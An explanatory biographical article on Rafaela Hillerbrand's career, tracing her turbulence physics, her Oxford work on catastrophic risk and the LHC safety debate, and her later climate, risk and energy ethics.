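# Rafaela Hillerbrand: career and main works, from theoretical physics and philosophy to technology ethics at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology

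## Training in philosophy and physics, 1995 to 2007

Rafaela Hillerbrand is a philosopher and physicist who works on the ethics of technology and on how reliable models and computer simulations are in science. She holds a doctorate in each subject and has been a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany since 2015. Her research group belongs to KIT's Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), which studies the likely effects of technologies on society to advise decision makers. Much of her work concerns energy, heat supply and mobility, according to KIT's *Kurzbiografie Prof. Dr. Dr. Rafaela Hillerbrand*, a short biography from winter 2019/20.

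The outline below combines two CVs, ITAS's *Prof. Dr. Dr. Rafaela Hillerbrand* and 4TU's *Rafaela Hillerbrand*. 4TU is the federation of the Dutch universities of technology, which includes her former employer in Delft. The CVs differ only on the start of the Aachen group, which is 2009 in the ITAS version and 2008 in the 4TU version.

| Years | Post or degree |
|---|---|
| 1995–2001 | Studies in physics and philosophy, University of Erlangen |
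| 2003 | Doctorate in philosophy, Erlangen |
| 2003–2004 | Research associate in theoretical physics, University of Münster |
| 2005–2006 | Visiting scientist, Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur, Nice |
| 2006–2008 | Senior research fellow, Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford |
| 2007 | Doctorate in theoretical physics, Münster |
| 2008 or 2009 to 2012 | Junior professor and head of a research group on ethics for energy technology, RWTH Aachen University |
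| 2010 | Substitute professor of philosophy of technology, University of Stuttgart |
| 2012–2015 | Associate professor, TU Delft |
| since 2015 | Professor, KIT |

### Two degrees at once

At Erlangen, Hillerbrand studied for a Diplom in physics and a Magister in philosophy at the same time, then the standard German first degrees. Her minor subjects were chemistry and fluid mechanics for the physics degree and political science for the philosophy degree. The fluid mechanics, which she studied as part of chemical engineering, was relevant to her second doctorate, on turbulence.

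During those years she spent two terms at the University of Liverpool, studying mathematics and physics. Well before energy became a subject of her philosophy, she also made two long research visits to the Joint European Torus at Culham in England, a large nuclear fusion experiment that used magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. It was the forerunner of ITER, the much larger international fusion reactor in southern France.

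### The philosophy dissertation

Hillerbrand completed her philosophy doctorate first, in 2003, with a dissertation on the ethics of technology that received the highest grade, summa cum laude. It became a 285-page book, *Technik, Ökologie und Ethik* ("Technology, Ecology and Ethics"), published by mentis in Paderborn in 2006. Some references date the book to 2005, but the library catalogue and the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Rafaela Hillerbrand* give 2006. The subtitle describes it as a normative-ethical discussion of the foundations of how people deal with science, technology and the environment. Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right and why, as distinct from the work of historians and sociologists who describe what people in fact think about technology.

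In 2005 the dissertation won the Lilli Bechmann-Rahn Prize of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). FAU's *Research Awards* currently describes it as a faculty prize for a particularly outstanding dissertation in the humanities or cultural studies.

Judging a technology means judging acts whose results nobody knows in advance. Philosophers have borrowed part of their vocabulary for this from decision theory. Readers need four terms to follow Hillerbrand's later work, beginning with the Oxford fellowship, which was about decisions made under such uncertainty. A single example can illustrate all four terms.

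Suppose a town can build a dyke for 2 million euros, and a flood would do 100 million euros of damage without the dyke and none with it. If hydrologists can put the chance of such a flood at 5 per cent, the town is deciding under *risk*, meaning that every possible outcome has a probability. *Expected utility theory* is the rule of weighting each outcome's value by its probability and choosing the act with the highest total. If value is measured in euros, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 million, or 5 million, while the dyke costs 2 million, so the town should build it.

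Now suppose the hydrologists can only say that the chance is between 1 and 10 per cent. The town then decides under *uncertainty*, because it has no reliable probability. The expected cost of doing nothing is between 1 and 10 million euros, and the rule leads to opposite decisions at the two ends of that range, with the change at a chance of 2 per cent.

*Consequentialism* is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences. If the council once promised a farmer never to build on his meadow, a consequentialist will consider the consequences of breaking the promise but give the promise itself no weight. Consequentialists often accept expected utility theory, but they don't have to. They can doubt that multiplying probabilities by utilities and adding the results is the right way to deal with a small chance of a catastrophe.

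### Heavy particles in turbulent flows

Hillerbrand moved from Erlangen to the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Münster, then to Nice in 2005, with support from the Zeiss foundation and the German Academic Exchange Service. In Nice she worked with the physicist Jérémie Bec, and with Massimo Cencini of the Italian research council CNR in Rome, on a problem relevant to clouds, among other things.

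Physicists call a particle that moves with the fluid around it, such as a speck of dye in water, a tracer. A water droplet in air is far denser than the air, so it lags behind when the air changes direction. An incompressible fluid cannot pile up anywhere, so tracers in it stay evenly distributed, but heavy particles still bunch together. This makes them collide more often, which matters for the formation of rain. At the time, there were no detailed and reliable predictions of the collision rate.

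Two mechanisms produce the bunching. Eddies fling heavy particles outwards, as a centrifuge does, into the calmer regions between them. Drag also damps the particles' own motion and draws their paths together. To study drag alone, Bec, Cencini and Hillerbrand used a simplified model flow in their short 2006 paper, *Clustering of heavy particles in the inertial range of turbulence*. The fluid's velocity in this model is random and independent from one moment to the next, so there are no lasting eddies to fling the particles outwards. However, the model fits only very heavy particles, whose response time is much longer than the time over which the real fluid keeps its direction.

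Within the model it is enough to follow two particles. If R is the separation between them, then

R̈ = −(1/τ) [Ṙ − δu(R, t)].

Here Ṙ is the speed at which the separation changes, R̈ is the corresponding acceleration, δu is the difference between the fluid's velocities at the two places, and the response time τ is how long a particle takes to adjust to the fluid's motion. Drag pulls the relative motion of the particles towards that of the fluid, and the pull is weaker when the response time is longer. The *Stokes number* measures the resulting lag as the response time divided by the time over which the flow changes. When it is near zero, the particles behave like tracers, and when it is very large, the fluid barely affects their motion.

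The result then depends on how rough the flow is, which is described by an exponent h. The typical velocity difference between two points in the fluid grows with their distance r as r^h. If h = 1, the flow is smooth, and halving the distance halves the velocity difference. If h = 1/3, halving the distance reduces the difference by only about a fifth, so even nearby points move quite differently. Both cases occur in real turbulence. Viscosity makes the flow smooth at the smallest scales, while at larger scales, in what physicists call the inertial range, a theory that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941 gives h = 1/3.

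In a smooth flow, heavy particles gather in fractal clusters, patterns that look alike at every magnification. The correlation dimension measures this clustering by how quickly the probability of finding two particles closer than r falls as r shrinks. For particles scattered evenly over a plane it is 2, and halving r divides the probability by four. If it were 1.5, halving r would divide the probability by only 2.8, and there would be an excess of close pairs at every scale, growing without limit as r shrinks. The three found that in a rough flow the dimension is the same as for evenly scattered particles, whatever the response time, and there are no fractal clusters. The particles still bunch somewhat, but the bunching has a preferred size.

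The reason lies in the Stokes number. A smooth flow has a single time scale and hence a single Stokes number. In a rough flow the number depends on how far apart the two particles are. Bec, Cencini and colleagues (2007), in *Stochastic suspensions of heavy particles*, a review with new results that Hillerbrand and Konstantin Turitsyn co-wrote, give it as

St(r) = D₁τ / r^(2(1−h)),

where D₁ is the strength of the fluid's fluctuations. Put in h = 1/3 and the exponent is 4/3. Halving the distance multiplies the Stokes number by 2^(4/3), which is about 2.5. Take a pair of particles whose number at some distance is 0.4. At half that distance it is 1.0, at a quarter 2.5 and at an eighth 6.4. While the two are far apart they mostly follow the fluid, as tracers would. Around a value of 1 the bunching is strongest. Closer still, the relative motion of the fluid changes too fast for them to respond,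 and they fly past each other in nearly straight lines, as if the fluid were not there. Particles that move like this distribute themselves evenly, so the bunching dies out at small distances and no fractal can form. With h = 1, on the other hand, the exponent is zero, the distance drops out of the formula, and whatever happens at one scale happens at all of them.

The simulations support this. When the group plotted the unevenness of the particle distribution against the local Stokes number, the points for different response times fell on a single curve for each value of h. Falkovich, Fouxon and Stepanov had already introduced the local Stokes number in 2003, and others had argued before the group that rough flows produce no fractals.

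The group also explained why roughness weakens the bunching. The relative velocity of a pair stays near zero most of the time, but occasionally a random push sends the two particles towards each other hard enough for the approach to reinforce itself. They come very close before their sideways motion carries them apart again. These rare episodes create the clusters. They also make the probability of very large velocity differences (suitably rescaled) fall as a power law with exponent 1 + 2/h, which is 3 for a smooth flow and 7 for a rough one with h = 1/3. Doubling an already large velocity difference makes it 8 times rarer in the smooth flow and 128 times rarer in the rough one. The derivation is heuristic, as Bec and colleagues acknowledge, but the exponents they measured in simulations agree with it.

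The 2007 review extends the analysis to how pairs of particles separate and to particles with slight inertia. Two heavy particles that start close together, with a large Stokes number, first move apart at a steady speed. Their Stokes number falls as the distance grows, and after a time of roughly τ they begin to shift to the separation law for tracers. Inertia therefore delays the ordinary spreading of a cloud of particles but does not change how it ends. For slight inertia, Bec and colleagues treat heavy particles as tracers in a flow with a small compressible drift added. It follows that the shortfall in the correlation dimension is proportional to the Stokes number, which simulations also confirmed.

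It is less clear how much of this holds in a real cloud. The simulations and the argument about close approaches are for two dimensions. In three dimensions, the equations have an extra term and the approximations no longer apply. The model also deliberately leaves out the eddies, which may empty whole regions of particles in real turbulence. According to an estimate in the 2006 paper, this effect could outweigh the one the model isolates.

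### The physics doctorate

Hillerbrand completed the second doctorate on 6 June 2007, again summa cum laude. The supervisor was Rudolf Friedrich of the Institute for Theoretical Physics, according to the University of Münster's entry for the dissertation, *Distribution of massless & massive particles in turbulent flows*. The "massless" particles are tracers and the "massive" ones are heavy particles. The Münster group also studied turbulence. The university describes its work as computing turbulent fields and the paths of passive particles in two and three dimensions, and analysing them with the theory of random processes. The dissertation shares its subject with the papers from Nice, but it is unclear whether they went into it, and the university's entry lists none of them as part of it.

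By then Hillerbrand had been in Oxford for some time. The 2007 review on suspended particles already lists the Future of Humanity Institute as her address.

The physics dissertation won a prize of its own, the 2008 science prize of the Ingrid zu Solms foundation. The foundation awards it to a young woman for an outstanding dissertation in the natural sciences, preferably in computer science, applied mathematics or physics. The call for the next round, in Physik Journal's *Notizen* (2009), set an age limit of 32 and prize money of 3,000 euros.

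## Catastrophic risk and climate ethics at Oxford, 2006 to 2008

When Hillerbrand arrived in 2006, the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford had funding for two more years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's prospects, including its possible extinction. Its first funds came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had given Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. Ough notes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that only a small part of this went to the institute.

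In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history by a long-standing member. The institute's first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement. Researchers there also began to study global catastrophic risks and methods for thinking about highly uncertain matters, and Hillerbrand worked on both. The institute later grew to around 40 people, but from 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

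*Dr. Rafaela Hillerbrand*, a 2008 biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, gives her title as James Martin Research Fellow in Global Risk Modelling, while her CVs list her as a senior research fellow. Her colleagues included Anders Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher. Two other colleagues, Nick Shackel and Peter Taylor, commented on her paper about climate change.

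### What climate models cannot settle

Hillerbrand wrote that paper with Michael Ghil, a climate scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. It appeared in a physics journal and grew out of a conference on the equations of fluid motion, a subject close to her turbulence research.

In *Anthropogenic Climate Change*, Hillerbrand and Ghil (2008) accept that people are changing the climate and ask where a duty to limit the change comes from. They argue that climate predictions alone cannot establish one. If the climate matters only because of its effects on people and other sentient beings, a rise in the mean temperature is neither good nor bad in itself. Researchers have to estimate future emissions, then the climate's response, then the consequences for people's lives, and every step adds uncertainty. They estimate the consequences with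 economic impact models, which express most harm in money and discount future losses at a fairly arbitrary rate.

Better impact models would not be enough either, because judging an action morally requires comparing it with the alternatives. Hillerbrand and Ghil cite the British government's Stern review, which put the cost of avoiding the major hazards of climate change at 1 per cent of world output, or about $450 billion a year. Providing 80 per cent of Africa's rural population with water and sanitation by 2015 would have cost an estimated $1.3 billion a year, about 350 times less. They object that hardly anyone makes this comparison, but they do not conclude that governments should fund water and sanitation instead.

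To make it, they propose expected utility theory, with total welfare as the value to maximise:

U = Σ λᵢUᵢ,

where Uᵢ measures how well an outcome fulfils the preferences of person i, and λᵢ is the weight that person receives. Utilitarians give everyone the same weight, including people not yet born.

Hillerbrand and Ghil admit that it is odd to put numbers on preferences, and that nobody knows what future people will want. They borrow an example from the environmental scientist Jesse Ausubel. In 1912, when the *Titanic* sank, icebergs were a serious danger to anyone crossing the Atlantic, but fifty years later travellers were flying over them. To foresee that, a planner would have had to predict how people would travel as well as where the ice would drift.

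Another problem is that reliable probabilities are missing for many effects of climate change, such as its influence on African farming and migration. Many environmental ethicists turn to the precautionary principle in such cases. In the version popularized by the philosopher Hans Jonas, people should abandon an action if they cannot rule out that it will cause severe or irreversible harm. Hillerbrand and Ghil object that both acting and not acting may have unacceptable consequences. If continued emissions could ruin harvests, and a very rapid cut could leave poor countries without the energy they need to develop, the principle forbids both courses unless there is a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

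Hillerbrand and Ghil conclude that expected utility theory is the only way forward, with *subjective probabilities*, or numerical degrees of belief, where observed frequencies are missing. This conclusion is too quick, because the objection works against a veto like Jonas's but not against the minimax rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule needs no probabilities, only a ranking of the worst outcomes. They mention it but do not show why it fails.

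Subjective probabilities can come from prediction markets or from the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds. But Hillerbrand and Ghil think that numbers cannot fully capture a scientist's trust in a theory, method or research group, which comes from years of practice and which outsiders cannot easily share. They therefore want scientists to carry out the cost-benefit analysis, because scientists can best judge how far to trust their own models. They want decision makers to set the rules for the analysis, because those rules express values. They conclude that the word "catastrophe" does not belong in the scientific debate on climate change, because it contains a value judgement.

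### A critic's reply

In October 2009 a blogger attacked the paper in *Night of the Living Benthamites*, a title that refers to Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism. The blogger's best point is that unchecked warming may undo whatever the $1.3 billion buys, because Africa is among the continents most vulnerable to climate change, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expected to worsen water shortages there. Mitigation is therefore a precondition for lasting aid to Africa rather than a rival to it. A world willing to spend $450 billion on the climate could surely also find another 0.3 per cent of that sum for water.

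This weakens the example more than the method. Drier wells affect human welfare, so the analysis that Hillerbrand and Ghil call for would have to include them. It would also have to count the people who need clean water long before any cut in emissions can affect the climate. But they never do this calculation, and by setting the two figures side by side they wrongly suggest that the investments are independent.

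The blogger also doubts that mitigation has a net cost, citing an IPCC estimate for 2030 that ranged from a 3 per cent loss of world output to a small gain. The paper contains no reply. However, a 3 per cent loss is well above the 1 per cent that Hillerbrand and Ghil assumed, so the estimate does not remove the trade-off.

The blogger also objects that the probabilities are missing, and writes that a method that needs quantities nobody has is "better known as 'guessing'". Hillerbrand and Ghil had raised this difficulty themselves and answered it with subjective probabilities. Their answer is only partial, because they also say that some of the relevant beliefs can rarely be put into numbers, but do not explain how the calculation should deal with those.

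They have a better defence against the charge of ignoring nature. Their welfare function covers anything that people have preferences about, so a redwood forest counts to the extent that people care about it. They exclude any value that nature has apart from sentient beings. They argue that such a value requires extra assumptions, and that rules on emissions have to convince people of many cultures and generations who may not share them.

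### The chance that the argument is wrong

Hillerbrand's best-known paper from Oxford is also mainly about the trust that scientists place in a theory or method. She presented it with Ord and Sandberg at the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* in July 2008, and the conference abstract named her first. The preprint followed that year, with Ord as first author, and the *Journal of Risk Research* published the paper in 2010.

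*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) begins with a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Because the experts who wrote the report might have made a mistake, their figure is the probability of the catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. A decision maker needs the overall probability, which also takes into account the chance that the argument is flawed.

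Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with the argument sound or with the argument flawed, so its probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, and ¬A means that the argument is flawed. The report provides only P(X|A), which is 10⁻⁹. Suppose that one argument in a thousand of this apparent quality contains a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

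P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds that the argument had been flawed would be about a thousand to one.

The correction matters only when the probability is very small and the stakes are high. With a reported risk of 10 per cent, the same assumptions would change the result to 9.99 per cent. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, but an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth considering.

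A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the reported one. Ord and colleagues reply that there is hardly any room below one in a billion, so nearly any other value will raise the total probability. When the reported probability is close to one, the same reasoning lowers the estimate.

Their figure of one flawed argument in a thousand is based on retraction rates. Journals have retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but one statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They concede that physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

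### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully, the three divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations. If the question is whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory might be Newton's mechanics. The model specifies which bodies to include and their positions, speeds and masses, and the calculations give their paths. The simplified flow in Hillerbrand's turbulence papers is a model in this sense.

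If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The model's term depends on T because a model built on a bad theory is unlikely to be good. The calculation's term is independent, since people can do correct arithmetic on false assumptions. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics is adequate for most asteroids but not for electrons in atoms. Risk analysts usually distinguish only between uncertainty about the model and about its parameters, which leaves out false theories and mistakes.

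All three failures have happened before. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15. Their theory was sound, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was flawed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.

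### The Large Hadron Collider

The paper's test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was due to switch on in September 2008. The LHC smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine, and some critics feared that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth.

Physicists had already answered similar fears about an older American collider, RHIC. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them. One analysis of this kind, which took about 30 steps, put the risk that a new form of matter would convert the whole planet below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a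 million times that bound.

The RHIC safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to observe its destruction. Ord and colleagues rightly cite this as evidence that experts miss serious flaws. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they still arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the case also shows that a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion.

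The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made three successive arguments that any tiny black holes produced by the LHC would be harmless. They first argued that the black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones produced by cosmic rays without being harmed. If that was also wrong, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter, or those produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument applies if the one before it fails.

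They then ask what it would take for the remaining risk to be acceptable. The second term of the formula cannot be larger than the whole, so P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A)P(¬A). Some 6.5 billion people were alive at the time. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths in return for the experiment, then

P(X|¬A)P(¬A) ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Ord and colleagues generously assume that only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed. Dividing by 10⁻⁴ gives

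P(X|¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 0.15 per cent.

If the safety argument failed, the chance of disaster would still have to be below 0.15 per cent, and the three saw no good reason to be confident that it was. They asked for further work by a group that included people from outside physics. They did not say that the collider was dangerous, although according to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the 2010 journal version, they concluded that the risks are larger than the official estimates.

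The limit on P(X|¬A) depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the three layers were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million, and the limit would rise to 15 per cent. They are not fully independent, if only because the same two physicists worked out all of them. Still, the example shows how much a second or third line of argument can help, and Ord and colleagues recommend adding them. They also suggest having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

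The weakest part of the analysis is P(X|¬A). The three admit that nobody has much idea of its value, and in effect they leave CERN to show that it is small. A physicist could reply that most conceivable experiments do not destroy planets, and that an error in one safety proof hardly changes this. Whether that is reassuring depends on how unusual the LHC was, which cannot be determined from the formula.

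### Objections and later use

Mangano heard Ord present the argument and was furious. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he said, according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord answered that the estimate should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, not to those whose effects people can correct later.

One objection discussed in the paper is that its argument seems to forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but with the LHC, physicists had described a possible mechanism and then given reasons to dismiss it. The two sides disagreed about how much risk remains from such a mechanism.

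Another objection is that the argument applies to itself, since the three may have made a mistake too. They agree, and calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, and a 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. Even someone who thinks they are probably wrong should therefore raise the report's estimate about a hundredfold.

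The physicist Adrian Kent had already made part of their case in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), where he warned that very small limits on a risk are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. He also stressed that the collider figures were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk might well be zero.

Early in 2009 the security specialist Bruce Schneier shared the paper on his blog in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*. One reader objected that a flaw in the safety argument would not make disaster certain. This is true, and the formula includes P(X|¬A) for that reason. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong drew the same distinction between the two kinds of confidence and added an exception. A ticket in a lottery with a billion players has a one in a billion chance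 of winning, and doubts about the lottery do not raise that chance, because a mistake is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) applies the argument to the courts, asking how a judge should treat a request to stop an experiment like the LHC. At the Oxford conference, Mangano had mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the survival of a certain kind of star if dangerous black holes were possible. Johnson considers such numbers nearly meaningless when the chance of a mistake is so much greater. He recalls that an LHC magnet failed in a 2007 test because engineers and four design reviews had overlooked a simple balance of forces. He advises judges to look instead at who carried out the safety assessment, what they stood to gain and how complicated their reasoning was.

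Others have reasoned in a similar way about artificial intelligence. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks people who dismiss its dangers whether they have allowed for their own chance of being wrong. He also discusses the worry that such reasoning forbids everything, and answers that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) rates all but one of the possible flaws in one safety argument about cyber misuse as highly likely.

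A recent survey shows how large the doubt about a theory can be. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked physicists whether empty space might be unstable, so that it could collapse into a different state and destroy everything in its path. People had feared that colliders might cause this disaster, too. Of the 20 who replied, 14 similarly explained that the Standard Model of particle physics predicts the instability but is probably wrong or incomplete at the relevant energies. Their estimates ranged from about 0 to 95 per cent. Stone and colleagues insist that the results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders. Some physicists had refused to take part because they feared that the press would report otherwise.

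## Energy ethics and risk theory at Aachen and Delft, 2009 to 2015

Hillerbrand moved from Oxford to RWTH Aachen University as a junior professor, a fixed-term post that Germany introduced in 2002 to let younger scholars lead their own research. The post came with an interdisciplinary research group called eet, short for "ethics for energy technology", which was part of the Human Technology Centre (HumTec). Two starting dates are recorded for the group, and the earlier one, 2008 in 4TU's CV, may be HumTec's.

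HumTec was a project of the Excellence Initiative, a competition through which Germany's federal and state governments funded research at selected universities. Hillerbrand also sat on the centre's steering group. In 2009 she was elected to the Young Academy, a body for early-career researchers at two German academies of sciences, and she was its spokesperson in 2010 and 2011.

### Doubts without numbers

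The 2008 climate paper had recommended subjective probabilities wherever reliable ones are missing. Hillerbrand took the opposite view in *Epistemic Uncertainties in Climate Predictions* (2009), an article in the *Intergenerational Justice Review*. The article argues that decision makers can neither ignore the unquantified uncertainties of climate models nor quantify them by assigning subjective probabilities. These uncertainties do not excuse political inaction, but the usual versions of the precautionary principle do not deal with them adequately.

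The example of the town with the dyke shows what is wrong with subjective probabilities. The dyke pays off if the chance of a flood is above 2 per cent, but the hydrologists know only that the chance is between 1 and 10 per cent. If one of them settles on 1.5 per cent and another on 5, expected utility theory implies that the first should save the money and the second should build, even though neither has learned anything new about the river.

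A defender of subjective probabilities can answer that the town has to decide anyway, and that a council that refuses to build is acting as if the chance were below 2 per cent. But the refusal is consistent with every figure below 2 per cent, so it does not show that the council believes any one of them, let alone that it has good reason to.

In a 2010 article on "non-propositional aspects" of modelling, in the journal *Analyse & Kritik*, Hillerbrand argues that nobody can fully quantify the uncertainty of a model's predictions about a complex system. Her reason is that building such a model relies partly on non-propositional knowledge. Knowledge is propositional if people can state it as a claim that is true or false, such as "ice floats on water". Knowing how to ride a bicycle is non-propositional, because a cyclist cannot pass it on by writing it down. The chemist and philosopher Michael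 Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

A global climate model, for example, typically divides the atmosphere into boxes many kilometres wide. Most single clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas. They can change the numbers in a formula, run the model again and report how far the results spread, but this spread does not include the chance that the formula itself is unsuitable. An experienced modeller will have a sense of how far to trust the formula, but that sense comes partly from years of watching such formulas work and fail.

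This is convincing for the climate of 2100, but less so for complex systems in general. Weather forecasters also rely on experience that they cannot fully explain, yet it rains on roughly 30 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. They find out every day whether they were right and adjust, which nobody can do for a forecast that reaches to the end of the century. The main obstacle may therefore be the lack of feedback rather than the tacit knowledge.

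### The Handbook of Risk Theory

In 2012 Springer published the *Handbook of Risk Theory*, which Hillerbrand edited with Sabine Roeser of TU Delft and two Swedish philosophers, Per Sandin and Martin Peterson. The editors wanted to provide an overview of the theoretical questions shared by the philosophers, engineers, economists, doctors and psychologists who study risk. The book begins with general issues, then covers specific risks, decision theory, the perception of risk, ethics and the place of risk in society. A shorter version, *Essentials of Risk Theory*, followed in 2013.

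A hypothetical chemical plant can show why the editors included so many disciplines. Suppose the plant exposes each of its 10,000 neighbours to a one in a million chance of death every year. That is one expected death per century, which a decision theorist can compare with the plant's benefits. A psychologist might find that the neighbours fear the plant more than the road outside it, although the road kills more people. Neither result settles whether it is acceptable to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it, perhaps for the profit of owners who live elsewhere.

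In her own chapter, Hillerbrand asks whether climate change is a risk in the sense used in decision theory. The chapter includes parts of the 2009 and 2010 articles, and she again concludes that climate science cannot provide the probabilities needed to use expected utility theory. The precautionary principle does not require probabilities, but Hillerbrand objects that it cannot adequately take account of fairness between nations or generations. The principle prohibits causing grave harm but does not specify how to divide the burden of preventing it.

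This leaves governments without a rule. The chapter outlines possible directions for research, and Hillerbrand argues that any adequate response to global warming has to address the gaps in knowledge and the moral questions together. The 2008 paper at least gave decision makers a method of calculation. The later position is easier to defend but less useful to a minister who must soon set an emissions target.

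### After Fukushima

In the 2009 article, Hillerbrand treated unquantified uncertainty as setting climate change apart from other energy problems, such as those of nuclear power. The contrast has a basis, since engineers can test pumps and valves and count how often they fail. But in March 2011 a tsunami more than twice as high as the operator had planned for flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Experts need models of undersea earthquakes to estimate the chance of such a wave, and these raise much the same doubts as climate models.

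A few months after extending the running times of the country's reactors, the German government appointed an Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its chairmen were Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the president of Germany's main research funding body. Hillerbrand was not a member, but according to 4TU she advised the commission and, after the accident, policy makers in Austria and Switzerland. 4TU gives no details of her advice, and there is no evidence that it affected the outcome.

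The commission reported at the end of May 2011. It recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within ten years, that the eight reactors already off the grid stay off, and that a parliamentary commissioner monitor the change. Its members disagreed about how to judge the technology. Some held that a nuclear accident could do such vast and lasting harm that nobody should weigh it against benefits at all. Others wanted to compare the risks of nuclear power with those of the alternatives. Both groups agreed on the recommendation because they thought Germany had safer ways to produce electricity.

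Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. A month later, an article from the Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, suggested that the anti-nuclear Greens might be taking moral perfectionism too far, since people who refuse to compromise can miss the good within reach. The article also discusses a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can save nineteen villagers by killing a twentieth. Even people who think he should do it may not blame him much if he cannot bring himself to. A verdict of simply "right" or "wrong" captures little of this, and Hillerbrand had already published an argument against such verdicts on nuclear power.

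### Delft and the capability approach

Hillerbrand moved to TU Delft in November 2012 as an associate professor, with a Delft Technology Fellowship, which the university uses to recruit leading women researchers. She stayed until March 2015. 4TU describes her research theme as the prospects and limits of quantitative approaches in science, and how ethical or political decisions can deal with unquantified information. In 2015 she and colleagues published a study of the values embedded in offshore wind energy systems and how to design the technology and its institutions with those values in mind. That year she also contributed a chapter on energy scenarios and sustainability to a collection on the ethics of nuclear energy.

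Hillerbrand used the *capability approach*, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, to judge what energy does for people. Sen and Nussbaum judge well-being by people's capabilities, meaning what they have a real opportunity to do and be. Sen illustrates this by comparing a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both eat equally little and may be equally hungry, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

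The approach also explains why equal resources may not be enough. Suppose two households receive the same amount of gas. One lives in a well-insulated flat and stays warm all winter, while the other has draughty windows and a sick child who needs more heat, and runs out in January. A planner who measures capabilities will find that the second household is worse off, which the amount of gas alone does not show.

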